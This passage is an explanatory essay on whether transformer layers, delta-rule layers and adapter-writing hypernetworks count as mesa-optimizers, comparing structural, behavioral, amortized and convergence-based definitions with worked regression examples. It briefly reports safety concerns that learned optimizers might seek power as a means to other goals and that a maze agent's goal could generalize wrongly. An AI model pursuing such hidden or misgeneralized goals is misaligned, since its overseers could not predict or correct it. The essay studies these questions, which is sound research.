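|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3 | 16.3 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The one-step version given only the examples is an ordinary hypernetwork, and it did far better than the one given only a gradient. A gradient leaves out information. For a model with one weight, starting at zero, the pair x = 2, y = 6 and the pair x = 3, y = 4 both give a gradient of −12, but the right weights are 3 and 1.33. No method given only this gradient can tell the two problems apart in one step.

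Gradients sometimes worked better than examples. On a task with images from up to 100 classes, the version that used only gradients had an error rate of 83.4% after ten steps, compared with 93.2% for the version that used only examples. Mittal and colleagues suggest that gradients are more reliable when there are many weights to find and few examples.

More steps helped in most tests, but each step also brought new data, so the gain doesn't come from repetition alone. Still, the version given only examples shows that a system can improve a set of weights step by step without computing a gradient or a loss at inference. It learned during training to lower the error with each step.

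### Calling the generator again after a failure

*vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork repeatedly to adapt a language model that acts as an agent. It starts from Doc-to-LoRA's trained hypernetwork and trains it further on records of successful attempts at tasks. The hypernetwork then generates an adapter from a task's instructions and some examples, and the agent tries the task with that adapter. If the agent fails, a supervisor, which may be the same language model, reads the record of the attempt and writes down what went wrong. The hypernetwork generates a new adapter from the same instructions and examples plus the latest feedback, and the new adapter replaces the old one. The cycle ends when the agent succeeds or after ten tries.

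On ALFWorld, the average success rate was 64.7% after one try and 92.7% with up to ten. Extra tries would help any agent that sometimes succeeds by chance, so a useful comparison is Reflexion, which puts the feedback in the prompt instead. It reached 78.8% with the same 4-billion-weight model and also had ten tries. Without the further training, the hypernetwork's success rate was near zero, so learning to store documents had not taught it to turn criticism into useful weights.

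Wen and colleagues describe the hypernetwork as a "back-propagation-free optimizer", with the written feedback as an error signal. Unlike a single call to Doc-to-LoRA, the cycle tries one adapter after another and continues or stops depending on whether the environment reports success or failure. These features belong to the whole cycle of agent, environment, supervisor and hypernetwork. The hypernetwork itself makes one pass per call, doesn't test its output, and would return the same adapter if given the same text twice.

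Unlike gradient descent, which updates the current weights at each step, the vSFT cycle generates each adapter from text alone. The hypernetwork doesn't take the previous adapter as input, so progress from earlier tries carries over only through the written feedback.

Zhong and colleagues also had CLIK's trained generator update its own previous adapter using the latest turn of a conversation. The average F1 on SQuAD over five turns was 25.2, compared with 46.3 when CLIK generated one adapter from the passage and kept it unchanged. CLIK had never been trained on adapters as input, and the numbers in an adapter are hard to interpret because many pairs of A and B can produce the same update. Mittal and colleagues' transformers could improve existing weights because they had been trained to do so.

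## Criteria for calling a system an optimizer, applied to these cases

Wen and colleagues called their adapter-writing hypernetwork an optimizer because of its role in a cycle of attempts and feedback. Hubinger and colleagues define optimizers structurally, so under their definition only the hypernetwork's internal workings count. Other researchers have proposed different criteria, such as whether a system reliably reaches a target, whether someone could give it a new objective, or whether the search happens during use or training.

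### Structure as a guide to what training produces

Evan Hubinger defended the structural definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI safety research. He wanted to know how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Many networks can do equally well on the training data, and which one results depends on the training method's inductive biases, meaning its tendencies to favor some solutions over others. Hubinger argued that these biases act on a network's internals. A search procedure is fairly simple and works in many situations, so training may well favor it. It is much harder to estimate how often training produces a system that merely behaves like an optimizer, because such a system could have almost any internal structure.

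Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly for behavior, and that researchers know little about what happens inside networks. Hubinger agreed, but replied that models can behave the same during training and differently later. For example, the agent trained in mazes with red doors behaved during training in a way that fits both a goal of reaching doors and a goal of reaching red things.

This argument is about models whose outputs match on the training data but differ elsewhere. It gives no reason to distinguish two systems whose outputs match on every possible input, such as a suitable linear attention layer and a program that takes the corresponding gradient step. Structure also matters in this argument mainly as evidence about future behavior, so someone could accept it and still think behavior is what counts.

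### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. In an early online discussion of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, a critic used this idea to argue against the structural definition. A tree behaves as if it were maximizing the sunlight on its leaves, and this description predicts how it will grow. For Dennett, it doesn't matter whether the tree or evolution did the necessary computation.

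The critic also doubted that an internal objective is a better guide to behavior in new situations. A game-playing network without search may keep scoring well wherever its training carries over, while a planning program with an explicit objective may fail in the same situations if it has learned a wrong model of its environment.

A co-author of the paper replied that any description of a system as pursuing a goal fails in some situations, and that knowing the mechanism helps predict which ones. Someone who knows that a program plans with a learned model can expect it to fail where the model is wrong, which they couldn't predict if they knew only that the program seems to pursue a high score.

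The regression example supports this reply. With a fixed projection matrix, listing both training pairs twice raised the loss from 3.25 to 8.5. Someone who treated the layer as pursuing a low loss would have predicted the opposite, but the result could have been calculated by someone who knew that the layer takes one step of a fixed size. The intentional stance is more useful for systems whose behavior is too complicated to calculate. For example, the entry on *Optimization* at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, says it is easier to predict that the chess program Stockfish will win than to predict how. The entry, which Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process". But it also says that an optimization process searches for actions and plans, so it doesn't leave out internal structure entirely.

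### The forum debate over the 2022 paper

The paper by von Oswald and colleagues first appeared in December 2022, and a LessWrong post, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, summarized it soon afterwards. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) commented that the paper was "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

The first commenter accepted that an optimization process was running inside these transformers but disputed its importance. He argued that much of the concern about optimizers is that they might seek power as a means to other goals. That would require an objective about consequences in the world, and a regression loss isn't one. The post's author answered that the 2019 definition doesn't require such an objective. If it did, the gradient descent that trains neural networks wouldn't count as an optimizer either. The commenter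 replied that he didn't deny that these systems are optimizers but thought most functions are safe to optimize.

This part of the dispute was about which optimizers are dangerous. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of optimizer* (2019) distinguishes systems that solve an optimization problem from systems that optimize an environment. All the systems compared here improve fit to data, not outcomes in the world, so they could be optimizers only in the first sense. Another participant in the thread still thought the result mattered, because it countered the argument that training would be unlikely to produce an internal optimization algorithm.

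### The changed-objective test

The forum writer nostalgebraist raised a different objection, that these transformers lack the explicitly represented objective the 2019 definition requires. Nostalgebraist wrote that it is "vacuous" to call something an optimizer if it can't adapt to a change of objective, because every program maximizes some function. One can always choose a function that is highest when the program does exactly what it does.

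The objection separates two kinds of program. One kind takes any loss and works out its slope. The other follows a fixed formula that happens to be the slope of a particular loss. In the one-weight model, a program of the first kind could estimate the slope by trying weights slightly above and below the current one:

slope ≈ [L(w + h) − L(w − h)] / 2h

With x = 2, y = 6, a starting weight w = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, a program of the first kind moves the weight to 1.2 if L is half the squared error. If a user replaces L with the absolute error, |wx − y|, the slope is −2 and the weight moves to 0.2. A program of the second kind also returns 1.2, but it contains only the formula w + 0.1(y − wx)x, so there is no L for a user to replace.

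According to nostalgebraist, the regression transformers perform "gradient descent on squared error" as one fixed operation, rather than applying gradient descent as a general procedure to a loss that could have been different. So if a language model works out from its prompt what to optimize, this result can't explain how, because the loss is built into the step.

The post's author found this persuasive and linked to it from the post, but asked where the boundary lies. Would it be enough if a transformer could switch between three losses depending on its prompt? What if the prompt had no effect, but a researcher could switch the loss by changing one number inside the network? How much of a circuit can a researcher change before it becomes a different circuit? The author suggested there may be no clear cutoff.

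For the constructed attention layer, the answer can depend on what counts as a new objective. If each token held two possible targets, y and z, changing the value matrix would make the layer take a gradient step on the squared error for z instead of y. But the layer can't take a new measure of error, at least not absolute error, because a step on absolute error from weights of zero uses only the sign of each target, and no matrix can turn a number into its sign.

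DeltaNet is a harder case. Its update adds β(v − Sk)kᵀ to the fast weights. Replacing the error v − Sk with the signs of its entries gives gradient descent on absolute error, so a programmer could change the loss by editing one line in the version that processes one token at a time. The faster version solves linear equations for a whole chunk of tokens at once. Taking signs makes those equations nonlinear, so the programmer would have to replace that method.

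The test also excludes some programs that most people would call optimizers. A regression program with a hand-derived gradient formula can steadily lower the error over thousands of steps, but it contains no loss function to replace, so nostalgebraist's standard excludes it along with the transformers.

### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge classifies systems by when the optimization takes place. A direct optimizer searches for a solution each time it meets a new problem. For example, a chess program may examine a tree of possible moves before it plays. An amortized optimizer did this work during training.

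Language models provide an example of both. If a second network scores a model's answers, a program can generate many answers to each question and return the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimization. Alternatively, a developer can train the model so that its first answer usually scores well. Both methods raise the score, but the first needs extra computation for every question and the second only during training.

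The difference matters most when a system has more computation or faces unfamiliar problems. Millidge argues that with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized one only becomes a perfect model of the solutions in its training data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power, whereas an amortized player would have to see millions of games. Because amortized systems depend on their training data, Millidge expects them to fail on problems far from it, while a direct optimizer can arrive at behavior unlike anything it has done before. Many systems combine the two, such as AlphaGo, which uses trained networks to guide its search through possible moves.

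By this criterion, a fine-tuning run is direct optimization and Doc-to-LoRA is amortized. Linear attention is harder to classify, because a layer trained on regression problems computes part of each solution from the prompt and gets the rest, such as the learning rate, from training.

Mesa-optimization, in Millidge's terms, means that amortized training has produced a direct optimizer inside a network. He thought this would be hard for current networks, since a forward pass has a fixed length and can't loop or branch as a tree search does. He thought it was more feasible across several passes, because a language model can write down intermediate results and read them again.

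A commenter on the post objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the many possible feed-forward networks, which run from input to output without loops, include some that search. A small example supports the objection. For the pair x = 2, y = 6, a network could compute the losses of the candidate weights 0, 1, 2 and 3 in parallel, getting 18, 8, 2 and 0, and a later layer could select the weight with the lowest loss. This network would represent the loss and compare candidates in a single pass. Its fixed depth limits how many sequential steps it can take, and its width limits how many candidates it can compare at once, but neither rules out search.

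The same commenter took language models' skill at imitating goal-directed people as a sign that the models do something close to search. Another replied that training on so much text might instead have taught the models heuristics that produce goal-directed behavior without search. We can't tell from the behavior alone which explanation is right.

### Selection, control and convergence

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to the structural definition, which he thought covered only one kind of optimization. In selection, a process tries out candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. In control, a process follows a single path and uses feedback to correct its course, as a heat-seeking missile does. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without comparing alternatives, so the structural definition excludes it. The definition also excludes the bottle cap,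 which, unlike the thermostat, doesn't respond to errors. A chess program does both selection and control, because it searches among possible moves but can play each game only once.

A delta-rule layer resembles a thermostat more than a search because it keeps correcting one set of fast weights without trying alternatives. The language model uses those weights for its next predictions, so every intermediate state matters, which Demski considered typical of control. A single linear attention layer with the constructed weights doesn't make such corrections, because it starts from zero and so never compares a prediction with a target.

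Demski was not sure that selection and control are two types of system. They may be two ways of analyzing the same system, with selection describing what happens inside it and control describing how well it performs, as seen from outside.

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system by how it converges rather than by its internals. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a small set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. His example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, later steps correct the error and the program still arrives at about 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change.

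DeltaNet passes a small version of this test. Suppose a text keeps repeating one unit-length key with the value 5, and β is 0.5. If someone overwrites the fast weights so that they return 13 for that key, the next three tokens bring the result to 9, 7 and 6. Plain linear attention adds 5 at every token, so if someone changes its total from 10 to 18, the next totals are 23 and 28 instead of 15 and 20, and every later total is also 8 too high.

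Flint applies his definition to whole systems and warns that the question "is X an optimizer?" may have no answer when X is only a part. For example, a person earning money is part of an optimizing system, but it makes little sense to ask whether the person's liver does the optimizing. The hypernetwork in Wen and colleagues' experiment could be a similar case, because it is a necessary part of a cycle that, as a whole, moves toward success from many different failed attempts.

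A commenter pointed out a gap in Flint's definition. A program could differentiate the formula for an objective and solve directly for the point where the slope is zero. The program has an explicit objective and accepts new ones, so it passes nostalgebraist's test. But it reaches its answer without a series of intermediate estimates that someone could disturb.

### Five systems compared

The table applies the criteria to five systems. The fine-tuning loop is ordinary training code that automatically computes the gradient of whatever loss the user supplies. The attention layer has the constructed weights and starts from zero. The hypernetwork is of the Doc-to-LoRA type, and the answers describe its use after training. The lookup table stores the attention layer's output for every possible input.

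| System | Is a loss represented? | Are candidates compared? | Do errors feed back? | Do more steps help? | Can someone substitute a new objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning loop | Yes | Only in a loose sense | Yes | Usually, up to a point | Yes, by editing the loss |
| Delta-rule layer | No, only its gradient formula | Only in a loose sense | Yes, at every token | They lower the inner error if β is suitable | By rewriting the update rule |
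| Linear attention, constructed weights | No | No | Not in one layer; yes from the second | More layers lower the loss if the step size is suitable | New targets, but not absolute error |
| Adapter-writing hypernetwork | None in its code; unknown in its weights | None in its code; unknown in its weights | No | No, a repeated call returns the same adapter | By retraining |
| Lookup table | No | No | No | No | By replacing its entries |

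The column on comparing candidates is the most doubtful, because researchers disagree about whether gradient descent itself compares candidates. In *Optimisation* (2026), Raymond Douglas lists gradient descent among processes that work by selection, alongside bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it can be seen as selecting among all the small steps available from its current position, using the slope to measure which is best.

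The dispute affects the structural definition, which requires a search. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, so they must use "search" loosely, to include a process that moves from one candidate to a better one without listing alternatives. A delta-rule layer also searches in this sense, since each update changes its fast weights to reduce an error. It still fails the definition, but only because it doesn't explicitly represent an objective.

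Whether the delta-rule layer represents an objective depends on what counts as representing one. At every token, the layer computes the error v − Sk, from which the squared error can be calculated. If the objective must be a number that the program calculates, the layer has none, but neither does a training program that uses a hand-derived gradient and never computes the loss. If it's enough for a program to compute how far it is from a target, the layer qualifies, and so does the second of two stacked attention layers.

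The hypernetwork's entries are marked "unknown" because there isn't enough evidence about its trained weights. Its code contains no loop, but a network could compare four candidate weights side by side without one. To fill in those cells, researchers would have to look for internal quantities that behave like a loss or like alternative adapters, and test whether changing them changes the output. Doc-to-LoRA's benchmark scores can't show whether the network searches, because a network that searched and one that didn't could produce the same adapters.

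The lookup table meets none of the criteria, although it gives the same outputs as the attention layer in the row above the hypernetwork. Someone had to run a calculation to fill it in, so in Hubinger and colleagues' terms it is a product of that calculation and does no optimizing itself. A single attention layer does not meet many more of the criteria. It differs from the lookup table mainly because it can take new targets and its results improve when more layers are added.

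### Editing the loss and compiling it away

The case for classifying systems by their implementation is clearest in the two one-weight programs that always agree. The first takes a gradient step from zero on a stored squared-error loss, and the second multiplies the input by the target and then by 0.1. A user can replace the loss in the first program but would have to derive a new formula to change the second, which has no stored loss. Anyone who may need to change a system's objective therefore has a reason to care which kind of program it is.

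But changing an explicit loss doesn't always change a program's answers. The first program gives the same answers if the user chooses the inner-product loss instead, because the two losses have the same slope at zero. Two programs can thus represent different objectives, reflecting what their programmers had in mind, and still behave identically for every input.

The case for going by function starts from compilers, which translate the code that people write into instructions for a machine. Many compilers also simplify it. The first program's calculation is

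w − 0.1(wx − y)x

Since w is always 0, a compiler can replace this with −0.1(−y)x, and then with 0.1yx, which is the second program. The compiler can also drop the loss, which was only needed to derive the formula. If the first program is an optimizer and the second is not, then compilation turned an optimizer into a non-optimizer, although no user could tell from its answers. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* similarly doubted how much internal structure can reveal about behavior, since a machine built to follow one strategy can emulate a machine built to follow another.

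A criterion can classify a program differently after compilation without being wrong, but there should be a reason why the difference matters. One good reason is that a programmer who keeps the source code can change the loss and compile again. Trained networks have no source code of this kind. To give Doc-to-LoRA a different objective, a developer has to change the distillation loss in the training code and train the hypernetwork again. The editable objective is part of the training setup, and the finished hypernetwork contains only the results of training on it.

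A compiler could in principle compute every answer in advance and store the answers in a lookup table. For the one-weight program, with x and y stored as 16-bit numbers, the table would have about 4.3 billion entries, which fits on an ordinary disk. A regression prompt with ten pairs, ten entries per input and one query contains 120 numbers. At the same precision, a table for all such prompts would need about 10^578 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A physical system that handles all of them must therefore do some calculation for each prompt. That calculation need not be a search, because a short formula can also cover every case.

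DeltaNet, for example, can be written as a token-by-token program or a chunked one. The update rule is easier to change in the token-by-token program, which matters to a programmer but not to a user or to someone predicting what the language model will do.

### Behavior under a wider range of inputs and interventions

A compromise is to define optimizers by what they do across many inputs and interventions, where an intervention is a change to something inside a running system. Two programs that give the same answers can respond differently when someone overwrites a stored number. This definition would keep the useful part of Hubinger's argument, because unfamiliar inputs can reveal differences that don't show up on training data. It would also include Flint's test of whether a system recovers from disturbances. In *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*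 (2026), a reply to a question on LessWrong gives a similar criterion: a system is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches its target from different starting points and past different obstacles.

Researchers have used such tests on the systems compared here. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained layer larger inputs than those used in training. The results strengthened the case for describing the layer as a gradient step, but didn't show that it contained a loss.

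One difficulty is deciding which interventions to compare. In the regression example with the query (0, 1), one step of gradient descent gives the weights (2.5, 1.5) and a prediction of 1.5. With enough further steps, the prediction settles at 1. If an experimenter overwrites the second weight with 2.5 after the first step, the prediction rises to 2.5. The program then compares its new predictions with the original targets and corrects the error, so the prediction still settles at 1.

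A stack of attention layers with the constructed weights makes the same predictions as gradient descent, but it doesn't store the weights that gradient descent would update. It keeps a running prediction for the query and the part of each target it hasn't yet accounted for. If the experimenter raises the running prediction to 2.5, the later layers don't correct it, because they never compare it with a target, and the stack ends at 2. Unlike gradient descent, the stack doesn't recover from the disturbance, so it fails this test.

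But the experimenter could also lower the second pair's remaining target from −1 to −2. Together, the two changes have the same effect as overwriting the weight, so the later layers correct the error and the stack ends at 1. The stack therefore recovers if the fair counterpart of changing one weight is a coordinated change to two stored numbers, but not if it is a change to only one. The definition doesn't specify which, and a researcher who chose the coordinated change would already be assuming that the stack represents a linear model.

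Testing whether a system is an optimizer by removing it altogether can also mislead. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines himself playing Go and trying to win, without knowing that a champion stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, yet he is clearly optimizing for a win. The same problem could arise in a network if another layer took over the work of one that a researcher had switched off, because the first layer would then look useless even though it normally does the work.

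The outcome can depend on whether the system is allowed to retrain after the intervention, as it did in the gradient-ascent experiments. A system may also pass the test on some inputs and fail it on others. *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* predicts that this will be common, because networks are often brittle and a learned optimization algorithm could stop working on unfamiliar inputs. Even a delta-rule layer's updates can reduce the error at one token but not at the next, because they no longer reduce it when β reaches 2.

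The answer to the original dispute depends largely on which interventions researchers may make. If they may only change the inputs, the attention layer and its lookup table will always behave identically, so this becomes a definition by function. If they may change any stored number, almost every difference in implementation will affect behavior somewhere, including differences between two versions of the same program. A useful definition needs a range between these extremes. Researchers could choose that range to suit a practical purpose, such as predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs or finding out whether its developers can change its objective. These two purposes require different tests, which may classify the same layer differently.
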